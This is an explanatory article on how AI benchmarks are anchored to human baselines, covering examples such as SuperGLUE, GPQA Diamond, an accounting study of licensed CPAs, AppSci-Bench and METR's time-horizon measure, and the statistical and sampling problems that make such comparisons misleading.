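# How AI capability benchmarks are anchored to human performance, and what they leave out

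## What it means to measure AI against people

An AI benchmark is a test with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same test to many systems and compare the scores. Companies quote the results when they release a new model, and policymakers use them when they write rules. Many benchmarks also include a human score, so that a system's result can be described as "better than the average adult" or "close to an expert".

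Benchmark designers start with an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as reading comprehension. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish the skill in a given format, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage, from the benchmark, which tests that skill with particular texts, questions and a metric. One of their examples, Cosmos, uses personal stories in English and counts correct answers. To run such a benchmark, a tester gives the system each question with fixed instructions, and a program compares the replies with an answer key. The score is the share of correct replies.

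There is no general way to prove that a benchmark score tracks the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers call the strength of that link construct validity. When construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks.

The system being tested is also often more than a model, because developers add search tools, calculators and programs that let the model act on a computer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends scoring the whole system, since a score for the model alone would not represent how the deployed system performs. Burnell and colleagues accept that the same model will then appear more capable with better tools, much as a person does with a calculator.

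### The human references in use

The most familiar way to measure AI against people is to give both the same test and compare their scores. On ClockBench, which tests the reading of analogue clocks, people scored 90.1% and the best model 50.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. To put different tests on one chart, the report divides each year's best AI score by the human score, so 105% means the AI scored 5% higher than people.

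AI systems can also be measured by the time people need to do the same work. METR, a research group in Berkeley, pays programmers to do assignments and records how long they take. It then describes a system by its time horizon, the length of human work at which the system succeeds at a stated rate. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this measure is attractive because easy and hard assignments share a unit. Scores of 40% on one exam and 90% on another have no obvious relation.

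Judges can also compare an AI system's finished product with one that a paid professional made, as they do in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

Some tests measure AI by what its work is worth on the labour market. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a test in which an AI agent does a job and passes if the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by money. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) discuss this test alongside a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, under which OpenAI would have to generate $100 billion in profits before it could declare artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with human-like breadth. They find the profit threshold unclear because it doesn't specify whether the AI must create new value itself or whether ordinary product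 income counts.

A profit target belongs to the broadest kind of reference, a firm's output, which covers what a company produces, spends and earns, and how many people it employs. Measuring against it means comparing a business with AI to the same business without it, and involves no test of a person or a machine.

### Why people, and which people

Researchers can rank AI systems against one another without human scores. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives three reasons to include a human comparison: it helps to show when AI can take over work that people now do, it informs judgements of risk, and policymakers and the public already have a sense of what people can and cannot do. The paper likens this comparison to Watt's horsepower, which turned something familiar into a unit that fits any machine.

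People vary in ability, so comparing AI with humans depends on which humans are meant. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that neither definition specifies whether the human is the best at each task, a random person or an average one. Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI, and report what percentage of them the system beats. Romero and colleagues want to use the world's population as the reference, and use language models to extrapolate to it from existing school and reasoning tests. The same system could score at the median of the first group and well above the median of the second.

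The conditions of the human test matter as much as the choice of people, especially in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers who include a human comparison to state how much time the participants had and what resources they could use. If participants had too little of either, they score artificially low, and the model may look more dangerous than it is.

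### Baseline, ceiling, headroom and saturation

Suppose a railway writes 200 questions about reading timetables and has 50 adults answer all of them. Their average score, 80%, is the **human baseline**, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks the AI is given. Ten entries in the answer key are wrong, so someone who answered every question correctly would score 95%. That is the **ceiling**, the highest score the test allows.

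Now an AI system scores 70%. Its **headroom**, the distance between its score and a chosen reference, is 10 points if the reference is the adults and 25 if it is the ceiling. If the railway had tested its own station clerks and they had averaged 92%, the headroom to that baseline would be 22 points. The next system scores 85%, which is above the adults, below the clerks and 10 points short of the ceiling. Later, five systems score between 93% and 94.5%. On 200 questions, luck can move a score by a point or two, so the test can no longer reliably rank the five and has reached **saturation**.

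Scores on real tests also rise until they near a ceiling. When MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics, appeared in 2020, the best language model scored 43.9%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which Lee says puts the ceiling near 93%. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and that ceiling.

Passing the human baseline and saturating a test are separate events. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out that models above the human score may still differ measurably from one another, in which case the test can still compare them. Their measure of saturation doesn't use human scores. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the random error they would expect in such a gap; the smaller the result, the stronger the sign of saturation. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language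 benchmarks showed saturation. They call it stagnation instead when the top models cluster well below the ceiling, because a better kind of model may still pull ahead.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the General Language Understanding Evaluation in April 2018. The benchmark combines nine existing tests and was designed to favour systems whose knowledge of language carries over from one task to another. In one test the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, in another whether two questions mean the same thing, and in several whether one statement follows from another. The average score at launch was 70.0.

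A year later, Nangia and Bowman (2019) published a human score for the whole set in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. They took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 questions per task. The human score was 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best system in May 2019. By early July, a system had scored 88.4.

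Nangia and Bowman had good reason to call their figure conservative. Their crowdworkers scored 66.4 on the grammar test, while linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 in earlier work. The best systems beat the crowdworkers by more than 12 points on one of the two metrics for the paired questions, but those systems had trained on 364,000 labelled examples. When the researchers cut the training data of BERT, a leading model at the time, to 1,000 examples, it scored below the crowdworkers.

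SuperGLUE, launched in May 2019, was meant to last longer than its predecessor, GLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) picked eight harder tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, and excluded any that required specialist knowledge, such as understanding medical notes or scientific papers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the eight task scores. People scored 89.8 and the best baseline system scored 71.5, a gap the designers expected to be hard to close. On 29 December 2020, Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 89.9.

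A model can have a higher average score than people without beating them on every task, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted. The model in *DeBERTa* (2020) had the higher average but trailed people on five of the eight tasks. It led by about nine points on one reading-comprehension task, MultiRC, and without that task people would have had the higher average by more than a point.

The human score on MultiRC is doubtful. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) were surprised by how often people erred on what are effectively true-or-false judgements, and suspected that pay, which nobody had disclosed, was a reason. They also found that on most SuperGLUE tasks, systems answered the full set of questions while people answered only a sample, in one case 3%.

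The systems were still not useful for much. Their output on SuperGLUE was a label or a choice from a short list, and DeBERTa could not have done a day's office work. Its developers denied that it came anywhere near human-level understanding. According to the Second Thoughts blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had already outscored people on a reading test by 2018 but were still "useless for most tasks".

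Researchers disagreed about the remedy. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a platform on which people try to write questions that the best current model gets wrong, while others check that the questions are fair. The test therefore gets harder as models improve. Bowman and Dahl objected that such questions guarantee low scores but not a valid test. A new model could rank first merely by making different mistakes from the model the question-writers had targeted. They preferred to repair ordinary tests with better questions, more accurate answer keys and enough items to detect small differences.

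Whoever was right about that, the episode showed that a human score describes particular people, paid at a particular rate, answering particular questions. A system can exceed that score without having the ability the test is named for. SuperGLUE also left out, by design, the specialist knowledge that many people need for their jobs.

### Task, job and firm

Papers on language benchmarks use "task" to mean a kind of question. In discussions of work, a task is a separate, defined piece of work, such as reconciling one month's bank statement. A **job** consists of many linked tasks plus responsibility for them. A bookkeeper, for example, also chases the missing receipt, decides which discrepancy matters, and answers to the owner when the tax return is wrong. A **firm** combines jobs with capital, customers and an organisation that holds them together. If software reconciles the statement in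 seconds, it has done the task, but the bookkeeper still has a job, and the firm sells no more than before until someone puts the freed hours to use.

Benchmarks almost entirely test individual tasks, because testers can define, isolate and mark them. Lee observes that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and other people, that the goal may shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Burnell and colleagues, who designed their tests to cover the whole range of human cognition, say that such tests cannot replace trials of a system in its intended workflow.

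Today's systems are far more capable than DeBERTa. Stanford HAI reported that by early 2026 the leading models had met or passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE and MMLU, and had reached or approached it on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. The best result on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, rose from about 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year. But company surveys and official statistics still show small effects from AI in most firms.

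## Tests scored against human test-takers

A human baseline comes from a separate experiment. Researchers choose who takes the test, how much they are paid, how long they have, which aids they may use and which questions they see. Each of these choices can raise or lower the human score.

### How researchers make a baseline

*AwarenessBench* (2026) compares language models' cognitive abilities with those of 36 people in three groups of 12: high-school students, doctoral students, and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. Separate groups make it possible to check whether a model that beats the students also beats the engineers. But the groups are so small that one participant scoring 40 points below the other eleven would lower the group's average by more than three points.

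*PICon* (2026), which tests whether chatbots that play a character stay consistent under questioning, used a stopping rule to decide how many people its human baseline needed. Its researchers paid each participant $30 and found them by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. They expanded the pool from 20 people to 63 over five waves and stopped because the averages no longer changed significantly from one wave to the next. This rule is lenient because each pool includes everyone in the previous one, so the two averages will tend to agree. It also can't detect a skewed sample. Friends of friends resemble one another, so the average may settle quickly on a value that is wrong for everybody else. The researchers accept that their sampling method limits how representative the baseline is.

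The *AwarenessBench* instructions told participants to expect at most five hours of work and to take a break every 60 to 90 minutes. They could use pen and paper, a calculator, and a dictionary or translation software for academic terms, but not search engines, chatbots or help from anyone else. Such restrictions keep AI out of the human score, but they can also remove resources that professionals normally rely on. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, in which 21 physicians averaged 20% and an AI system scored 80% to 85.5%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues, as they could with a difficult case in a hospital.

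People are slow and expensive to test, so they seldom answer a whole benchmark. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark for models that process sound, has about 6,000 questions covering 32 abilities. The researchers drew 20 questions at random for each ability, 640 in all, and gave each of 24 participants 100 of them. This produced 2,400 answers, fewer than four per question. The researchers averaged the answers to each question and used those averages to calculate the overall human score. They then recalculated the models' scores on the same 640 questions in the same way. Without this step, a difference between people and models could mean only that the sample was easier or harder than the full test. The SuperGLUE comparison had this weakness because people answered only a sample of the questions the systems answered.

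The human score also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded, yet essentially every puzzle was solved by at least some people, according to Margondai and colleagues. "Human performance" is therefore 62% if it means a typical attempt and close to 100% if it means what somebody in the group could do. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score as 95.0%, which is between the two. On the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline describes how efficiently people act, not whether they answer correctly, and OpenAI quotes the test's organisers as saying that the same model beat it on 96% of levels.

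Finally, the human score needs a margin of error. Researchers often run a model several times and report how much its score varies, but that does not show how the result would change with different participants. *HugAgent* (2025), which tests whether models can predict an individual's reasoning, estimated this by drawing 54 people at random from its 54 participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculating the results, 1,000 times over. On predicting how a person's beliefs would change, the highest estimate for any model was 72.7 and the lowest for people was 80.9, so the gap was clear. On inferring what a person currently believed, the ranges overlapped, and the paper claimed no difference.

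Even there, the human and model scores measure slightly different things. The human figure in *HugAgent* comes from 13 participants who retook the test after 14 days, and it measures how well people agree with their own earlier answers. A model below that figure predicts a person's answers less well than the person's own earlier answers do, but it may still do better than a friend or a stranger would.

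Readers can judge a human baseline only if the developer reports how it was obtained. For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between their test and the model's. Under this standard, a developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. The reports were consistently weak on example questions and on details of how the developers had prompted and equipped the model.

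### GPQA Diamond and the choice of experts

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics. Its questions are meant to be too hard for people outside the field, even when they can search the web. The 198 hardest questions make up GPQA Diamond, which became one of the most quoted tests of scientific ability in AI.

In September 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and compared their scores with those of its new model, o1. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Many claims that AI had overtaken people with doctorates come from this comparison. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) made the narrower claim that the result meant only that o1 was better at some problems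 that a PhD "would be expected to solve".

Other human scores for GPQA were already available. Margondai and colleagues report that when its creators built the test in late 2023, experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes the experts themselves identified. *All evaluations*, a catalogue from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, also lists 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would yield 25%.

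When AI reached "human level" on this test depends on which human score is used for comparison. The best model of 2023, GPT-4, scored 39%, already above the skilled non-experts but 26 points below the experts' 65%. When OpenAI introduced a newer science test called FrontierScience, it compared the same 39% with an expert baseline of 70%, a gap of 31 points. In September 2024, an early version of o1 scored 73.3% on Diamond, above the 65% and 70% baselines but below the 74% one. The full o1 scored 77.3% on a single attempt, above all three.

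These figures mix different sets of questions as well as different people. Margondai and colleagues give 65% as the experts' score on GPQA, while Artificial Analysis lists it beside the Diamond subset, on which OpenAI's own recruits scored near 70%. It is also unclear whether the experts' slips should count against them. The 65% reflects how the experts performed on the day, while the 74% is closer to what they knew. The 65% is therefore more useful to a laboratory deciding whether to trust a chemist or a model on a quick question, and the 74% is more useful for comparing their knowledge of chemistry.

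On a single attempt, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The expert score of about 70% is an average over all three sciences, so it doesn't show whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry. The "PhD" in the comparison is also several people, since a physicist facing a question on genetics is a skilled non-expert, and no one in the sample had to answer the full set of questions in all three sciences as o1 did.

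The choice of expert score hardly matters for today's models on this test, because the leading systems are some 20 points above even the highest one. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running *GPQA Diamond* on new models because it is saturated. On tests where models and people are still close, a nine-point shift in the baseline, like the difference between 65% and 74% here, can change which is reported as ahead.

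### What usually goes wrong

Drawing on a review by Wei and colleagues, Romero and colleagues list the recurring faults of human baselines: small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. Researchers tend to recruit whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. Most of these people come from rich, Western countries and have more schooling than the average adult, yet the paper may describe their score as that of "humans".

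These faults make one another worse. Suppose 12 people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average is 15 divided by the square root of 12, or 4.3 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 60% to 80%. A model that scores 75% could be reported as five points above "human level", but that difference is well within the margin of error. If the 12 people were also colleagues of the researchers, even this interval is too narrow, because it accounts for chance in sampling from people like them but not for how they differ from everyone else.

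These comparisons can also be flawed on the AI side, because papers often test outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text stated when the test took place, so many of the dates behind that estimate are inferred. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the gap was about a third as large. Just over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A paper reporting that AI performs worse than doctors may therefore have tested an older, cheaper model rather than the best one available.

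Romero and colleagues also raise a problem that better recruitment would not fix. A human baseline applies only to the test on which it was measured, so when models saturate that test and researchers replace it with a harder one, someone has to find and pay a new group of people.

### Mercor's accountants

Human baselines would be most useful for professional work, where they are also hardest to obtain. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, October 2026) provides one for accounting. Barton works at Mercor, which recruits professionals and sells the data they produce to AI developers.

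Mercor hired 12 certified public accountants licensed in the United States, with an average of about five and a half years of experience. Each completed four scenarios based on the month-end close, when a company settles its accounts for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The scenarios were simplified versions of tasks from APEX-Accounting, a benchmark Mercor had built to test AI.

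The accountants averaged about 37%, with results on individual scenarios ranging from zero to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. The best accountant did worse than the leading models.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored close to zero on these tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Mercor had designed the study to measure how much AI would help the accountants, but several models already had perfect scores, which left no room to measure an improvement. Some cheaper models, including the openly available Qwen3.5-122B, still scored below the accountants.

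Barton also compares costs. Claude cost $0.21 for each scoring criterion it met. The accountants cost $10.35 for each one they met, about 49 times as much, at the median US wage for their occupation. Part of that difference comes from the criteria the accountants missed. If they had met every criterion in the same hours, their cost would have fallen to roughly $3.80 per criterion, or 18 times Claude's. A firm would also have to pay someone to prepare the files and check the result, whether Claude or accountants did the work.

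The small samples are a lesser weakness of this comparison. An average from twelve people is imprecise, but sampling error could not plausibly account for a 63-point gap. Claude's twenty perfect attempts are weaker evidence of its reliability than they seem. They covered only four scenarios, and if the attempts were independent, a system that failed one time in eight would have a 7% chance of succeeding in all twenty.

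The task writers had originally designed the tasks to make models fail, so they included many realistic requirements that were easy to overlook. The requirements built on one another, so one missed number could ruin the score. The writers expected junior accountants to average 30% and mid-level ones 55%. The participants' 37% was close to the forecast for juniors, but they were licensed and had more than five years' experience. They were arguably mid-level accountants, in which case they fell well short of the forecast. The 37% does not mean that accountants get most of their ordinary work wrong, and one task writer said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

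Mercor kept the test to medium-length tasks with clear instructions so that one person could finish it. The participants had no coworkers to ask and no history with the company whose books they were closing. An accountant who has closed the same books for two years knows which supplier always invoices late and whom to call about a strange entry. Without that context, the tasks were harder for people. The test design also left out the parts of the job where Barton expects people to matter more as AI takes over the structured work: talking to clients, asking the right questions and building up knowledge that nobody has written down. The skills that remained were attention to detail, searching files and following instructions closely, which are the ones current models are best at.

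The study firmly supports a narrow conclusion, that the best models are now faster, cheaper and more accurate than licensed accountants working alone on well-defined exercises of an hour or two with everything necessary in the files. Barton also concludes that benchmarks should move on from existing human work towards tasks that were previously impossible or too expensive, some of which take many experts tens of hours to build. Mercor supplies expert-made data and stands to gain if developers agree, which is a reason to read this broader argument with care but doesn't count against the scores.

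### When the people use AI too

Mercor's baseline describes accountants working without AI, and *AwarenessBench* banned chatbots. As more professionals use AI every day, such baselines are less and less representative of how people work. Letting participants use AI makes the conditions realistic, but the score then reflects the AI's abilities as well as theirs.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026) uses this second approach. It tests whether a model can do the work of an applied scientist who builds AI agents for businesses. The model receives a vague request from a simulated customer, played by a language model that reveals details only when asked. The model being tested then explores the customer's systems, builds an agent and submits it, and the researchers test that agent on new cases. The seven assignments range from checking supplier invoices to serving bank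 customers.

For the baseline, two people attempted each assignment, neither of whom had written it. They had a flexible limit of four hours and could question the same simulated customer and use the same development systems. They could also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared the people's scores with the average score of three agents that Opus 4.8 had built without human help, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

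| What the agent had to do | The two people, with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Check supplier invoices | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarise customer calls | 0.45 and 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Find policy violations in documents | 0.43 and 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Make presentation slides | 0.43 and 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Serve airline customers | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions about accounts and sales | 0.51 and 0.70 | 0.65 |
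| Serve bank customers | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0.09 |

The better of the two people beat the model on six of the seven assignments, while the weaker one lost to it on four. The people averaged 0.58 over all seven and the model 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance with two attempts per assignment. The people were more clearly ahead in learning what the customer needed. They drew out 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the newer Claude Opus 5, the best of the models.

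In this comparison, "human" means a person working with Opus 4.8. The difference between the columns therefore estimates what a person adds to the model, not what the person could have built alone. The estimate is imperfect. The people worked in Claude Code, while the model on its own worked in a simpler framework that the researchers had written. The choice of framework can matter a good deal. In one pair of settings, Opus 5 scored 59% in Claude Code and 45% in the researchers' framework, on a stricter measure that counts the worst of three builds. The comparison also used only the model's successful builds, which makes the model look better.

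A baseline from people using AI tools also dates quickly. The same people might score higher if they were given Opus 5. Unaided scores are more stable because human ability changes slowly, so they suit researchers who want a fixed point for measuring AI progress. Researchers who want to know whether AI can replace a worker's present output need to test people with the tools they now use, and repeat the test as those tools improve. A paper that reports "the human score" should state whether the test-takers used AI.

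### Testing a broad sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose to improve human baselines by testing a larger and more representative group of people on a wider range of abilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties.

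Researchers would put together several tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty. They would keep the questions private so that developers could not train on them, and have an outside party audit the tasks and results. The adults in the sample, all with at least an upper secondary education, would then do the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI. Burnell and colleagues set the education requirement as a compromise between covering a broad range of human ability and learning how a system would cope with practical situations that call for adult knowledge and schooling.

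The result is a profile with one percentile for each of the ten faculties. If a system outscores 930 of 1,000 adults on reasoning but only 400 on attention, it is at the 93rd percentile for reasoning and the 40th for attention. A single average would hide the weakness in attention. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real situations, while one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring a system to equal the best person tested but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum score is hard to calculate.

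This proposal would solve several of the problems above. People and models would face identical questions, and the comparison would use the full spread of human scores instead of a single average. The proposal also includes a margin of error that reflects the quality of the tasks, how well they isolate the faculty being tested, and the randomness of the AI's answers. That margin should also reflect the sampling of people, which *HugAgent* measured, because only ten people in a sample of 1,000 score above the 99th percentile.

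This method is still only a plan. Burnell and colleagues find that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so researchers would first have to write much of the test material. Recruiting a sample that represents adults worldwide would also be costly, because it would require translated tests and participants in dozens of countries. A sample from a single rich country would be affordable but would bring back much of the old bias. Once a system outscores everyone in the sample, its percentile can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than they are.

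### Rating the questions and extrapolating to the world

Romero and colleagues want a scale that extends beyond the best person in any sample and applies across tests, so they describe the questions before bringing in people. The descriptions come from ADeLe (annotated demand levels), the method Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues present in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* has since published the paper, according to *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved.

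ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unusual the question is, and volume, which reflects how long it takes to read and complete. For example, in a well-known psychology puzzle, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it. This question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applies written rubrics for all 18 scales, which allowed Zhou and colleagues to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

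They then run an AI system on the rated questions and measure how its success falls as each demand rises, which gives the system an ability level on every scale. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, a reason that can't be read from an overall benchmark score. Zhou and colleagues found that their ratings predicted success on individual questions better than rival methods did, especially on benchmarks that weren't used to train the predictor.

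The scales also separate real difficulty from the effects of a test's format. Multiple-choice questions are easier because people and models can guess, so Zhou and colleagues record how guessable each question is on a separate, nineteenth measure. Grading several questions as one makes a test harder to pass, even if each question is still easy. If a test of ten simple sums gives credit only when all ten are right, someone who gets each sum right 90% of the time will pass just 35% of the time. This explains some of the difficulty of the accounting tasks in Barton's study, where one overlooked number could make the result wrong. Those tasks measure sustained accuracy over many steps at least as much as knowledge of accounting.

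A level of 3 on one of these scales does not yet mean anything in human terms. Romero and colleagues supply that meaning by defining a question's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly under exam conditions, and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, each additional level makes success ten times rarer. If half the world would succeed, the level is 0.3. If one person in ten would, it is 1, and if one in a thousand would, it is 3. Level 5 means one person in 100,000, or about 80,000 people alive today. No sample of ordinary size would contain even one of them, and yet the scale has a place for what they can do.

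One of their questions comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. It gives a formula relating the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. In the PISA sample, 19% got it right, which would be level 0.72. But 15-year-olds at school don't represent everyone, since most adults finished their mathematics lessons long ago and some never had any. If only 8% of all people would answer correctly, the level rises to 1.10.

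Nobody has given this question to the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate the 8%. They give it the question, the correct answer, the 19% and a description of the students, and instruct it to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. They do this for five sets of human results: PISA, another international school test called TIMSS, the reasoning tests of the International Cognitive Ability Resource (ICAR), the UK Biobank health study, and a set of 401 questions answered by 189 British and American residents.

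Romero and colleagues use these estimates to test whether a base of 10 fits every ability. For each scale, they select the questions on which that demand is the highest or tied for highest, average the difficulty for people at each rated level, and fit a straight line to the averages. A slope of m gives a base of 10 to the power m. The base is about 32 for volume, so each step up the scale makes success 32 times rarer. It is 17 for attention, 5.1 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 1.26 for spatial reasoning, where about a fifth fewer people succeed at each step up. Level 4 in spatial reasoning and level 4 in attention are therefore far from equally rare among people. After correcting for these differences, they find that current AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other dimensions.

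Some of these lines are unreliable. Each is fitted to at most five averages. For atypicality, the line explains 12% of the variation, and for understanding other minds it slopes the wrong way, implying that more people can answer the harder questions than the easier ones. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions at the upper levels.

The larger doubt is about the language model's estimates. Romero and colleagues checked them using data with known success rates. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. This worked well on ICAR, where five models were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and their predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.92 to 0.98.

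The paper also provides a baseline for those correlations, which is to assume, without using a language model, that everyone performs like the subgroup. On ICAR, this gives an average error of 6.8 points and a correlation of 0.95. The models' high correlations are therefore not very impressive, although the models did roughly halve the error and rank the questions by difficulty more accurately. The test is also easy because each subgroup is part of the whole sample that the model has to predict, so the model is given some of the answer. About three quarters of the people in ICAR's original sample lived in the United States, and predicting that sample's results from one of its subgroups is much easier than predicting humanity's results from that sample.

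TIMSS is closer to the real problem because it covers many countries. The best of the five language models had a correlation of 0.71 and the worst 0.53, while the subgroup's own unadjusted rate had a correlation of 0.83. The best model's average error was slightly smaller than the unadjusted rate's, at 12.1 points against 12.9, but all five models made the estimate worse for ranking questions by difficulty.

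The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02, no better than chance, for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as evidence that the method degrades predictably with cultural distance, and hope that better models and data will correct it. That is possible, but most of the world's people live outside the countries where the method works, and the extrapolation is meant to account for them.

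The models' estimates for the world population varied widely. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the students' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points. Some difference is expected, since the students who took the test don't represent the world population. Nobody knows how large that difference should be, but the estimates are too far apart to all be close to the truth.

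Because the scale is logarithmic, the same error in the estimated share shifts the level more when the true share is small, which is where the scale is supposed to be most useful. The best ICAR results had an error of 3 percentage points. If the true share is 50% and the estimate is 47%, an error of that size moves the level by 0.03. If the true share is 4% and the estimate is 1%, it moves the level by 0.6. For the rare skills at levels 3 to 5, the true share is a tenth of a percent or less, so an average error measured in whole percentage points gives no assurance that the estimated level is accurate.

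It is also debatable whether the world's population is the right reference. It includes small children and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reach this "human level" more easily than that of healthy, educated adults. They reply that the population only fixes the units, much as the length of the average foot could fix a unit of length. Any group, from schoolchildren to surgeons, can then be placed on the scale. The reply is fair, but a unit has to be measurable. The 18 ratings can already help explain why a system fails at a question without any human sample. To support the claim that only one person in a thousand could answer it, researchers would need to test people in places such as Indonesia and Morocco and see how far off the language models' estimates were.

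## Tasks measured by the time or money a person would need

METR's time horizon is based on working time, which is easier to measure than how rare a skill is in the world's population. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They estimated that the best systems of the day, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that took people around 50 minutes, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

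### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR needs tasks of very different lengths. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Witkin, breaks down the original 170. Sixty-six are single steps that take people between one and 30 seconds, 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the tasks as self-contained and precisely specified, with results that a program can score. A typical long task might be debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

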